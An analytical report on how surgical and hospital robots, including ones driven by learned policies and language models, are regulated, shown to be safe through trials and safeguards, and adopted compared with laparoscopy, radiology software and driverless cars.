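In July 2026 the EU postponed those duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, a year later than first planned, and 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as certain biometric systems. One reason was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the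 harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

The industry had wanted more than a delay. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argued that the existing device rules alone should cover AI in medical devices, and objected that industrial AI won an exemption after pressure from Germany while medical devices did not. Makers of AI surgical robots must therefore comply with both the AI Act and the device rules, as the law firm Taylor Wessing confirms. The Commission must decide by August 2027 where the device rules already give equal protection, so that makers can skip some duplicate duties.

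If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before August 2028, it can go on selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Makers therefore have a reason to launch before then and leave the design alone, which is hard to do with a robot whose control policy improves through retraining. For systems assessed under the Act, makers can carry out changes they specified at the first assessment without a new one, much as under an American change-control plan.

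### Delivery robots and other physical AI

A hospital delivery robot is legally a machine, not a medical device. In the United States, a hospital can buy one without any agency having approved it, though the hospital may ask for a certificate from a testing laboratory. In Europe, the manufacturer of an ordinary machine can usually do the safety assessment and attach the CE mark itself.

Engineers can use several standards, but none was written for a busy hospital ward. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots that fetch things. ISO 10218, rewritten in 2025, covers industrial robots. The new version has fuller requirements on safety functions and cybersecurity, and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a space with workers. It excludes robots used in health care, but designers borrow its methods.

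One of those methods is to limit force. In the earlier guidance, a robot that traps part of a person against something may press with up to 140 newtons on the hand or chest but only 65 on the face, about the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object. Those limits come from studies of when adults start to feel pain. A push that a factory worker would hardly notice could make an unsteady 85-year-old with thin bones fall and break a hip, so a hospital robot needs lower limits and has to avoid most contact.

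Emergency stops are less safe for robots that balance on two legs or two wheels. Cutting the power makes a fixed arm safe and leaves a four-wheeled cart standing still, but a humanoid robot falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. A designer might have the robot kneel before it switches off, but then the stop takes seconds and depends on the software still working. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must keep themselves upright.

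The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. If a machine depends on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour for a safety function, such as detecting people in its path, an outside body must assess it. A maker can avoid this by using the learned policy only to choose routes and relying on a conventional laser scanner to stop the machine.

The 2026 amendment also moved machinery out of the main part of the AI Act. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then the general safety requirements still apply, though EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, notes that no harmonised AI standards exist under the machinery rules. A surgical robot and a delivery robot that both rely on machine learning will therefore come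 under different laws, even if they work in the same hospital and the same company trained both.

### How many operations would prove a robot safe?

Suppose a robot has done n operations without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the operations are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

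The robot SRT-H clipped and cut on eight pig organs without a failure. With only eight trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 31%, so it could still fail nearly one time in three. After n operations without a failure, the limit is about 3/n when n is large. After 1,500 such operations it would be 0.2%, about the rate of serious bile duct injury in laparoscopic surgery among Medicare patients.

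A single failure makes the requirement much larger.

| Failures seen | Operations needed for a 95% upper limit of 0.2% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,500 |
| 1 | about 2,400 |
| 2 | about 3,100 |
| 3 | about 3,900 |

A robot can be safer than the limit requires and still fail a trial that allows no injuries. One that injures 0.1% of patients, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 1,500 operations without an injury. To have a 74% chance, it would need a true rate of 0.02%, so a company that plans a trial of exactly 1,500 patients is counting on its robot being about ten times as safe as the limit.

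Comparing a robot with surgeons takes far more patients, because chance affects both groups. The usual formula for the number in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With injury rates of 0.2% and 0.3%, n is about 39,000 per group, or 78,000 patients in all. A hundred hospitals that each enrolled 300 patients a year would need more than two and a half years to reach that total. If both rates are really 0.2%, a non-inferiority trial would need fewer patients, about 31,000 per group, to rule out an excess of 0.1 percentage points.

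Numbers like these are possible for common operations, since American surgeons remove hundreds of thousands of gallbladders a year, but only after the robot is in wide use. Waymo could compare its crash rate with human drivers' only because its driverless cars had covered so many miles. A robot's record also covers only one version of its software, so if the maker retrains the policy every three months, regulators have to judge how much of the old record still applies.

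Developers can run the policy on recordings of past operations and check which tube it would have cut. Testing on 1,500 recordings costs much less than performing 1,500 operations. This tests what the robot recognises but not how it handles tissue, because the tissue in a recording responds to the surgeon's movements, not the robot's.

A simulator can show how tissue would respond to a robot's actions, provided its model of tissue is right. Participants at the Indianapolis workshop on medical robotics valued simulators for rehearsing rare emergencies without risk, though Wachs adds that simulators are often only as good as their data. Developers can also count near misses, such as when an instrument heads for the wrong tube before a person stops it. Near misses are more common than injuries, so a trend shows up sooner, but the count helps only if fewer near misses mean fewer injuries.

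### Safeguards around a learned policy

Because proving a learned policy safe by counting is so slow, engineers also put simpler safeguards around it. The policy proposes a movement, and a separate program with a few fixed rules allows, changes or stops it. This program is small enough for engineers to analyse fully. Wang and colleagues propose a surgical copilot that would work this way, making small choices only within limits approved beforehand and growing more cautious as its sensor readings became less certain.

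A force limit is the simplest such rule. The robot stops or yields when an instrument's force exceeds a set value, which protects tissue from tearing. The right value depends on the tissue, since a force that safely lifts the liver could rip a small duct. A force limit also doesn't prevent mistakes that take very little force, such as cutting the wrong tube with scissors.

A forbidden zone keeps the instrument out of a region. Knee robots already use one, but in soft tissue the zone has to follow an organ that moves. Its margin must be at least:

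margin = v × τ + v² / (2a) + e + m

Here v is the speed of the instrument, τ the delay before it starts to brake, a its braking rate, e the error in locating the tissue and m the distance the tissue might move in the meantime. At 10 millimetres a second, with a delay of a tenth of a second and braking at 100 millimetres per second squared, the robot needs 1.5 millimetres to stop. If the location error is 3 millimetres and breathing moves the duct by 2 millimetres, the margin grows to 6.5 millimetres. Halving the speed reduces that margin by less than 1 millimetre, so better sensing matters much more than better brakes.

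Better sensing is hard to verify. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2025) review methods for estimating depth from an endoscope's images and note that accurate measurements of the true depth are unavailable in living patients, so researchers use computer-generated scenes, scans of models or reconstructions from video. Shiny wet surfaces, bleeding, moving tissue and instruments in the way all degrade the estimate. This makes it hard for a designer to state the error e for a real operation. A surgeon may have only a few millimetres to work in around an inflamed gallbladder, so a zone wide enough to be safe could prevent the operation.

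A monitor checks for signs that the policy may be unreliable, such as an image unlike anything in its training data. It is less useful if it tends to fail in the same cases as the policy. If the policy picks the wrong tube in 0.4% of operations and the monitor independently catches 90% of those errors, 0.04% of operations end in injury. If half of the policy's errors come from anatomy that also misleads the monitor, and the monitor catches 90% of the rest, the figure is 0.22%, more than five times as high. SRT-H's correction flag comes from the same network that plans its next task, so it isn't an independent check. A monitor that used another kind of evidence, such as a fluorescent dye that makes bile ducts glow, would be more likely to catch what the camera missed.

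Monitors also raise false alarms. A monitor that checks every three seconds makes 1,200 checks an hour. If one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm, the monitor will needlessly stop the operation more than once an hour on average, and surgeons would soon learn to dismiss it.

The last safeguard is to hand control back to a person, which takes time. If the surgeon needs ten seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the controls, the robot has to keep the patient safe until then. A robot that is pinching a bleeding artery has to keep pinching with the right force, even after its software detects that it can no longer interpret the scene. Engineers therefore have to design and test a holding action for every step of the operation.

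## Is the need for a body what slows automation?

In the 1980s Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that computers do well at things people find hard and badly at things people find easy. Moravec wrote in the 1988 book *Mind Children* that a machine could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or on an intelligence test, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, and people who expect humans to keep doing physical work for a long time often begin their argument with it.

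Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing how much computation they take. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it.

The paradox predicts the order in which machines learn to do things, such as chess before laundry, but not whether the gap lasts five years or fifty. Whether the need for a body will slow automation for long depends on why physical skill is hard for machines and whether those reasons are going away.

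### Touch, data and heavy robots

In September 2025, Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the lag will be long. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and now works at a company that builds wheeled warehouse robots. The essay is about humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, which their makers expect to do any manual job without changes to the workplace.

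Programs that transcribe speech, label images and write text learned to do so from huge amounts of data, and humanoid companies hope robots can learn to use their hands the same way. Brooks argues that in each case engineers had first converted the raw signal into a form that kept what mattered. Telephone engineers, for example, had spent decades working out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. Tesla and Figure, two of the companies Brooks criticises, train their robots largely on video of people's hands, which does not record touch.

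Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with a Swedish laboratory's recordings of a woman lighting a match. She normally took seven seconds, but after the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled several attempts and took four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, and no robot hand has nearly as many. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. In February 2026, *Fortune* reported that he still thought investors were wasting their money (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

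Surgical robots help test this argument. For most of its history, the da Vinci gave surgeons no sense of touch through the controls. *Trends in the diffusion of robotic surgery* (Marcus, Hughes‐Hallett and colleagues, 2017) lists this among the reasons surgeons may be reluctant to use a robot. Surgeons still cut and sewed with it in millions of operations, judging tension by how the tissue stretched. They had handled tissue with their own fingers for years, so their memory of how it felt may have made up for the missing touch. SRT-H, the robot that clipped and cut on pig organs, had no such memory and worked from camera images, but the tissue did not bleed.

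A reader of the essay raised a similar objection, that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and holds a job. Brooks replied that she could not do everything factory workers and nurses do, such as finding the right object in a pocket by touch. Keyhole surgery takes place entirely in front of a camera, so it may need less touch than many ward jobs, such as feeling for a vein or helping a frail patient to stand.

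Physical data are also slow to gather, because somebody has to move a real robot to produce them. SRT-H learned from about 20 hours of demonstrations. But if each of the 3.1 million da Vinci operations in 2025 involved an hour at the console, surgeons made more than three million hours of expert movements in front of a camera that year, about 150,000 times what SRT-H had. Researchers can rarely get the movement records that go with the video, so surgical data are scarce largely because of who controls those records.

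Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that today's robots may be four times larger than they need to be, so the price of the hardware might fall by three quarters, far less than the price of computing has fallen. Even that would not change the cost of robotic surgery much. In the earlier example of a hospital doing 250 robotic operations a year, each operation cost $3,700 more than a laparoscopic one. If the robot's $2.1 million price fell by three quarters, each would still cost $2,800 more, because the service contract, the instruments and the longer operation would cost the same.

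Finally, a physical mistake can injure someone. Brooks gives the example of a robot falling. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass and the energy its motors must use to keep it upright both increase eightfold. So even if a child-sized humanoid is fairly safe to stand beside, a full-sized one may not be. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized robot when it walks, and hospital corridors are often narrower than that. This argument applies to robots with legs, but not to delivery robots on wheels.

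### General models at the controls

The evidence against Brooks has grown quickly since the essay. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth attempt was strikingly good. Painting a picture of a bridge is a forgiving task, but the arm was cheap and nobody had built the model specifically for it.

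XDOF, a company that makes equipment for robotics research, has measured the same kind of system more carefully. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, XDOF gave models control of a real two-armed robot for 16 tasks and ran each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model was also the first to tie a knot in a rope and to unfold a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

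Brooks had already allowed for some of this. The essay quotes another roboticist, Benjie Holson, who observes that folding shirts and towels takes little force and only one to three centimetres of precision. So a robot could handle cloth well and still be far from able to pick up a match. XDOF also tests whether the robot can hold something without crushing it, and GPT-6.2 Astra improved on that task too.

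Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) makes the boldest forecast. Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies, combines many benchmarks into one index, which rates each policy by its odds of outscoring π0, the best policy of October 2024, on the same benchmark. For two years the leading policy's odds doubled about every five months. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks, and GPT-6.2 Astra's odds are now about 100 to 1. On precision tasks, where Playground had measured no progress in the year to August 2026, the leader's odds rose 21-fold in three months.

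Language models can outscore an old policy more easily than they can finish a job. On a benchmark with real robots, the best one completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that if the pace since September holds for another year, the best system will complete nine in ten, taking about three minutes and $12 for each. At the slower two-year pace, it would complete about a quarter.

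The fast projection rests on very little data. Two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, raised the top score on the index by 281 points within eight days in November. On Playground's scale, that multiplies the odds about fivefold and accounts for most of the ninefold gain of the past three months. Playground suspects that the laboratories have begun training their language models specifically for robots. If so, some of the jump may be the easy early gains from a new kind of training. Models built only for robots are still improving at the slower rate.

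Even $12 a task is expensive for ordinary work. A porter paid $20 an hour would take 36 minutes to earn that much, and few hospital errands take that long. A smaller model that runs on the robot may be much cheaper, but Playground finds that the most capable systems now cost the most.

### Car parts, dishes and freeways

The closest thing to a test in a real workplace took place on car production lines. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable model of this kind. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid made by Apptronik used the model at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The robot moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the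 production line needed them, and it succeeded 96% of the time.

Google DeepMind did not publish how many attempts the robot made, how long it worked or how fast the line was moving. If the 96% is the success rate for single parts, a robot that couldn't correct itself would fill a container of 20 parts without a mistake only 44% of the time. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that in the laboratory, the same model's success rate rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, but only from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

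In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts per task, kept its own notes and code, and then faced ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving the package in the way, although Moravec considered walking a hard skill. GPT-6.2 Astra also played every melody on a toy piano and fitted every part onto a moving cart. But the nine models together put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The remaining difficulty seems to be handling slippery or floppy things in tight spaces, which abdominal surgery also requires.

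Self-driving cars are the most advanced machines that act alone in public. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (*Fortune*, November 2026) reports that Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Driving is physical, dangerous and heavily regulated, so none of these features can stop automation by itself.

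In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, and it took until 2020 to open driverless rides to the public. Manufacturers had been building good cars for a century, so the vehicle itself was not what slowed the project. Driving is also an unusual physical skill because the car should touch nothing but the road, whereas a surgeon has to handle tissue, which changes shape with each touch.

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Other drivers carry on when one human makes a mistake like this, but all of Waymo's cars run related software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in the others. Surgical robots that shared software would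 have the same problem. If one cut the wrong duct, hospitals might have to stop using all of them until engineers found the cause, and would need surgeons who could take over the waiting patients.

### The argument from organisations

Even if Playground is right about capability, adoption may take longer. Going from one in ten tasks to nine in ten within a year would be a rise of 80 percentage points. At its recent pace, the share of gallbladder removals done with robots would take about 14 years to rise that much.

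Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their argument doesn't depend on robots staying clumsy. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think such obstacles should prompt people to ask how trials could be faster, and they criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention in many fields, and that safety is a major reason.

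Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended tasks. This helps explain why a robot may master conveyor-belt work long before surgery. A robot's attempt to fit a part onto a cart can be checked within seconds and repeated thousands of times. A surgeon can remove a rectal tumour in what looks like a clean operation and learn three years later that the cancer has returned. An AI that recommends cancer drugs faces the same delay, even though it has no body.

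The Indianapolis workshop on medical robots gives some support to the organisational view. Wachs reports that the workshop identified gaps in data, testing methods, regulation and training. These gaps also hold back medical software.

### Comparing technologies

A technology's history can help separate these explanations if two cases differ in one factor and are otherwise mostly alike. The table lists five cases relevant to hospitals.

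| Technology | Who or what supplies the skill | How far it has spread | Human work it has taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laparoscopic gallbladder removal | Surgeon | About four in five American gallbladder removals within four years | None |
| Da Vinci | Surgeon | More than 3 million operations a year | Some holding of tissue and the camera |
| Hospital delivery robot | Robot | A small minority of hospitals | Walking, but not loading or unloading |
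| Driverless taxi | Car | More than half a million rides a week | Driving |
| Software that reads medical scans | Software | Widely on sale | Some measuring and sorting |

The da Vinci depends more on human skill than the delivery robot does, yet it has spread much further. That rules out the simplest account of how the need for a body slows automation, which is that robots are kept out of hospitals because they can't work independently. But the two robots differ in nearly everything else, including what a hospital gains from them. A da Vinci helps to attract surgeons and patients, while a delivery robot saves walks that mostly take under a minute.

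Delivery robots are a better test of the other explanations because they don't need FDA clearance, their mistakes are rarely serious, and nurses mostly welcome them. Proof of safety and long training therefore can't explain why hospitals have so few. The remaining possible reasons are that the robots save too little time for their price, have trouble with lifts and locked doors, and need help when they get stuck. The first would also apply to software that saved nurses a minute at a time, but the other two arise because the robots have to move through a building made for people.

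Hospitals have automated a lot of physical work, usually by changing the work so that the machine needed little skill. Pneumatic tubes carry samples without having to navigate corridors. Laboratories have used automatic machines to test blood since the late 1950s, when the American company Technicon began selling the AutoAnalyzer, which mixed and measured samples that technicians had handled one by one. These machines have bodies, and a wrong result can harm a patient, yet they spread widely and saved a great deal of labour. Blood samples are easy to standardise because every tube can be the same size, while patients' abdomens and busy corridors can't be standardised.

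### What happened around 1990

Laparoscopic gallbladder removal was also a new physical method that could maim a patient if the surgeon got it wrong. Erich Mühe did the first one in Germany in 1985, and French surgeons developed the method from 1987. American surgeons began using it in 1988, and by 1992 they used it for about 80% of gallbladder removals.

On a logistic curve, the laparoscopic share of gallbladder removals would have risen from 10% to 90% in about two to four years, assuming it was between 0.1% and 5% in 1988. At its 2018 to 2025 rate, the robotic share of keyhole gallbladder removals would take about 14 years to make the same rise. The organ, the risk to the bile duct and the kind of hospital were the same, so none of these can explain the difference in speed.

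Laparoscopy differed from robotic surgery in several other ways. Open gallbladder removal left patients with a large wound, several days in hospital and weeks off work, while many laparoscopic patients went home the next day. The robot's improvement on laparoscopy is much smaller. Laparoscopic equipment was also far cheaper than a da Vinci, and many hospitals already had some of it because gynaecologists used it. Patients asked for the new operation, and surgeons who could not offer it lost business to those who could.

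As with the robot later, training was not much of an obstacle. Many surgeons learned the method on weekend courses, often practising on pigs, and bile duct injuries rose as the operation spread. Most of the change had already happened by 1992, when New York State's health department, after a series of deaths and serious injuries, told hospitals that surgeons should do about 15 supervised operations before working alone.

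Laparoscopic surgery increased the demand for labour, the opposite of automation's usual effect. Steiner, Bass and colleagues (1994), in *Surgical Rates and Operative Mortality for Open and Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy in Maryland*, found that gallbladder removals per head rose by 28% between the late 1980s and 1992. More patients, or their doctors, chose to go ahead because the operation was easier.

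Laparoscopy therefore shows that hospitals can adopt a risky physical method within a few years when patients gain a lot and the equipment is affordable. It doesn't show how fast a machine could take over the surgeon's work, because people supplied all the skill. Thousands of surgeons already knew the anatomy and only had to learn a new way of reaching it. A robot that operated alone would have to learn both, but once one robot had learned, its maker could quickly copy the skill to all the others.

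### The same robot in English hospitals

England allows a closer comparison because its hospitals used the same robot for several kinds of operation under one public health service. Marcus and colleagues counted operations of three kinds in NHS records from 2006 to 2014.

| Operation | Robotic, 2006–07 | Robotic, 2014–15 | Laparoscopic, 2014–15 | Open, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate removal | 5.8% | 62.7% | 20.7% | 16.6% |
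| Removal of part of a kidney | 0.2% | 27.0% | 24.6% | 48.4% |
| Abdominal hysterectomy | 0% | 1.4% | 23.6% | 75.1% |

Marcus and colleagues conclude that the robot's cost might explain a late start but not why the three operations differ so much. They suspect that surgeons see little point in using a robot for short, fairly simple operations, especially if they can already do them laparoscopically.

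For hysterectomy, another possible reason is that gynaecologists found it hard to get time on England's early robots, which hospitals bought mainly for prostate surgery. This can't explain the gap between prostate and kidney surgery, because urologists do both.

American surgeons use robots more than English surgeons do, most likely because of how each country pays for and sells surgery. Robots did 5.4% of English keyhole hysterectomies in 2014–15, while in Truveta's American records the share was 39.4% in 2018. The years and the ways of counting differ, but not enough to explain a sevenfold gap, and both countries used the same machine for the same operation. Marcus and colleagues mention research suggesting that advertising to patients pushed competing American hospitals to buy robots.

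### Do surgical robots save labour?

Surgical robots have not saved labour so far, if that means less of the surgeon's time per operation. In Intuitive's pooled analysis, robotic operations took 24 minutes longer than laparoscopic ones. Marcus and colleagues likewise cite research in which hysterectomy took significantly longer with the da Vinci than by ordinary laparoscopy. If every da Vinci operation in 2025 took 24 minutes longer, the total would be about 1.2 million extra hours of operating-room time. That figure is rough, because the 24 minutes compares the robot only with laparoscopy, and some of those patients would otherwise have had open surgery.

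Economists who studied whole hospitals have found a gain. In *Efficiency and productivity gains of robotic surgery*, Laia Maynou, Alistair McGuire and Victoria Serra-Sastre (2024) used English NHS records from 2000 to 2018 to compare hospitals before and after they acquired a robot for prostate surgery. Patients' stays fell by about half. Hospitals that adopted the robot did 21% to 26% more prostate removals, and labour productivity rose by 29%, while the number of urologists stayed fairly stable.

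These results are compatible with longer operations, because a surgeon's output over a year also depends on beds, clinics and follow-up visits. A patient who leaves two days earlier frees a bed for the next one. But without the robot, many patients in those years would have had open surgery, so part of the gain comes from smaller cuts, which laparoscopy also provides. English prostate surgery was also moving into fewer and larger hospitals at the time, so some of the rise may come from some hospitals taking patients from others, as in Japan and the United States.

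The gain in England came from organising care around a robot that a surgeon controlled throughout. No surgeon stopped operating because of it, and the NHS did more prostate removals than before. Hospitals in the United States have even less reason to want a robot that replaces the surgeon, because surgeons there usually bill separately. The hospital would pay for the more expensive machine, and whoever pays the surgeon would keep the saving.

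### Reading scans, a job without a body

Reading scans is a fair comparison with surgery because it also takes years to learn and a missed tumour can be fatal, but it requires no physical skill. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because software would do better within five years.

By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. Radiologists, who were in short supply, still read the scans and signed the reports. Most of the software did one narrow job, such as flagging a possible stroke so that a doctor looked at that scan sooner.

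In both surgery and radiology, then, machines became common while a doctor remained responsible for each patient. Reading scans doesn't require a body, so the high stakes, the payment rules and the range of unusual cases must be able to produce this result on their own. They may do the same in surgery. But software became capable earlier in radiology. Programs were matching radiologists on particular kinds of scan years before any robot could clip a duct on a dead pig's gallbladder. Hospitals still had to trust those programs and change their routines to use them, whereas surgical robots had little skill until very recently.

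### How far the hospital evidence reaches

For most of the period since 2000, Intuitive made nearly all the surgical robots for soft tissue. It earns money from every operation, and its customers are hospitals that rely on surgeons to bring in patients, so it had good commercial reasons to build a better instrument for the surgeon and few to build a substitute. Ten competing makers might have tried to automate stitching or camera control much earlier. With only one history to study, nobody can tell how much surgeons' continuing role is due to the difficulty of the work and how much to one firm's choices.

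Surgery is also an extreme case among physical jobs. A warehouse robot that drops one parcel in a hundred may still be worth having, and its owner can find that out in an afternoon. Results from operating rooms will therefore overstate how hard it is to automate a warehouse, and a hospital ward will be harder to automate than results from sorting metal brackets suggest.

The largest gap in the evidence is time, because the relevant technology is new. STAR sewed bowel in living pigs in 2022, SRT-H clipped and cut tissue in 2025, and language models began to control robot arms well only in the autumn of 2026. Hospitals have had about a quarter of a century to adopt robots that surgeons steer. They have never been able to buy a robot that operates on soft tissue with a learned policy, so their slowness to use one is not yet evidence of anything.
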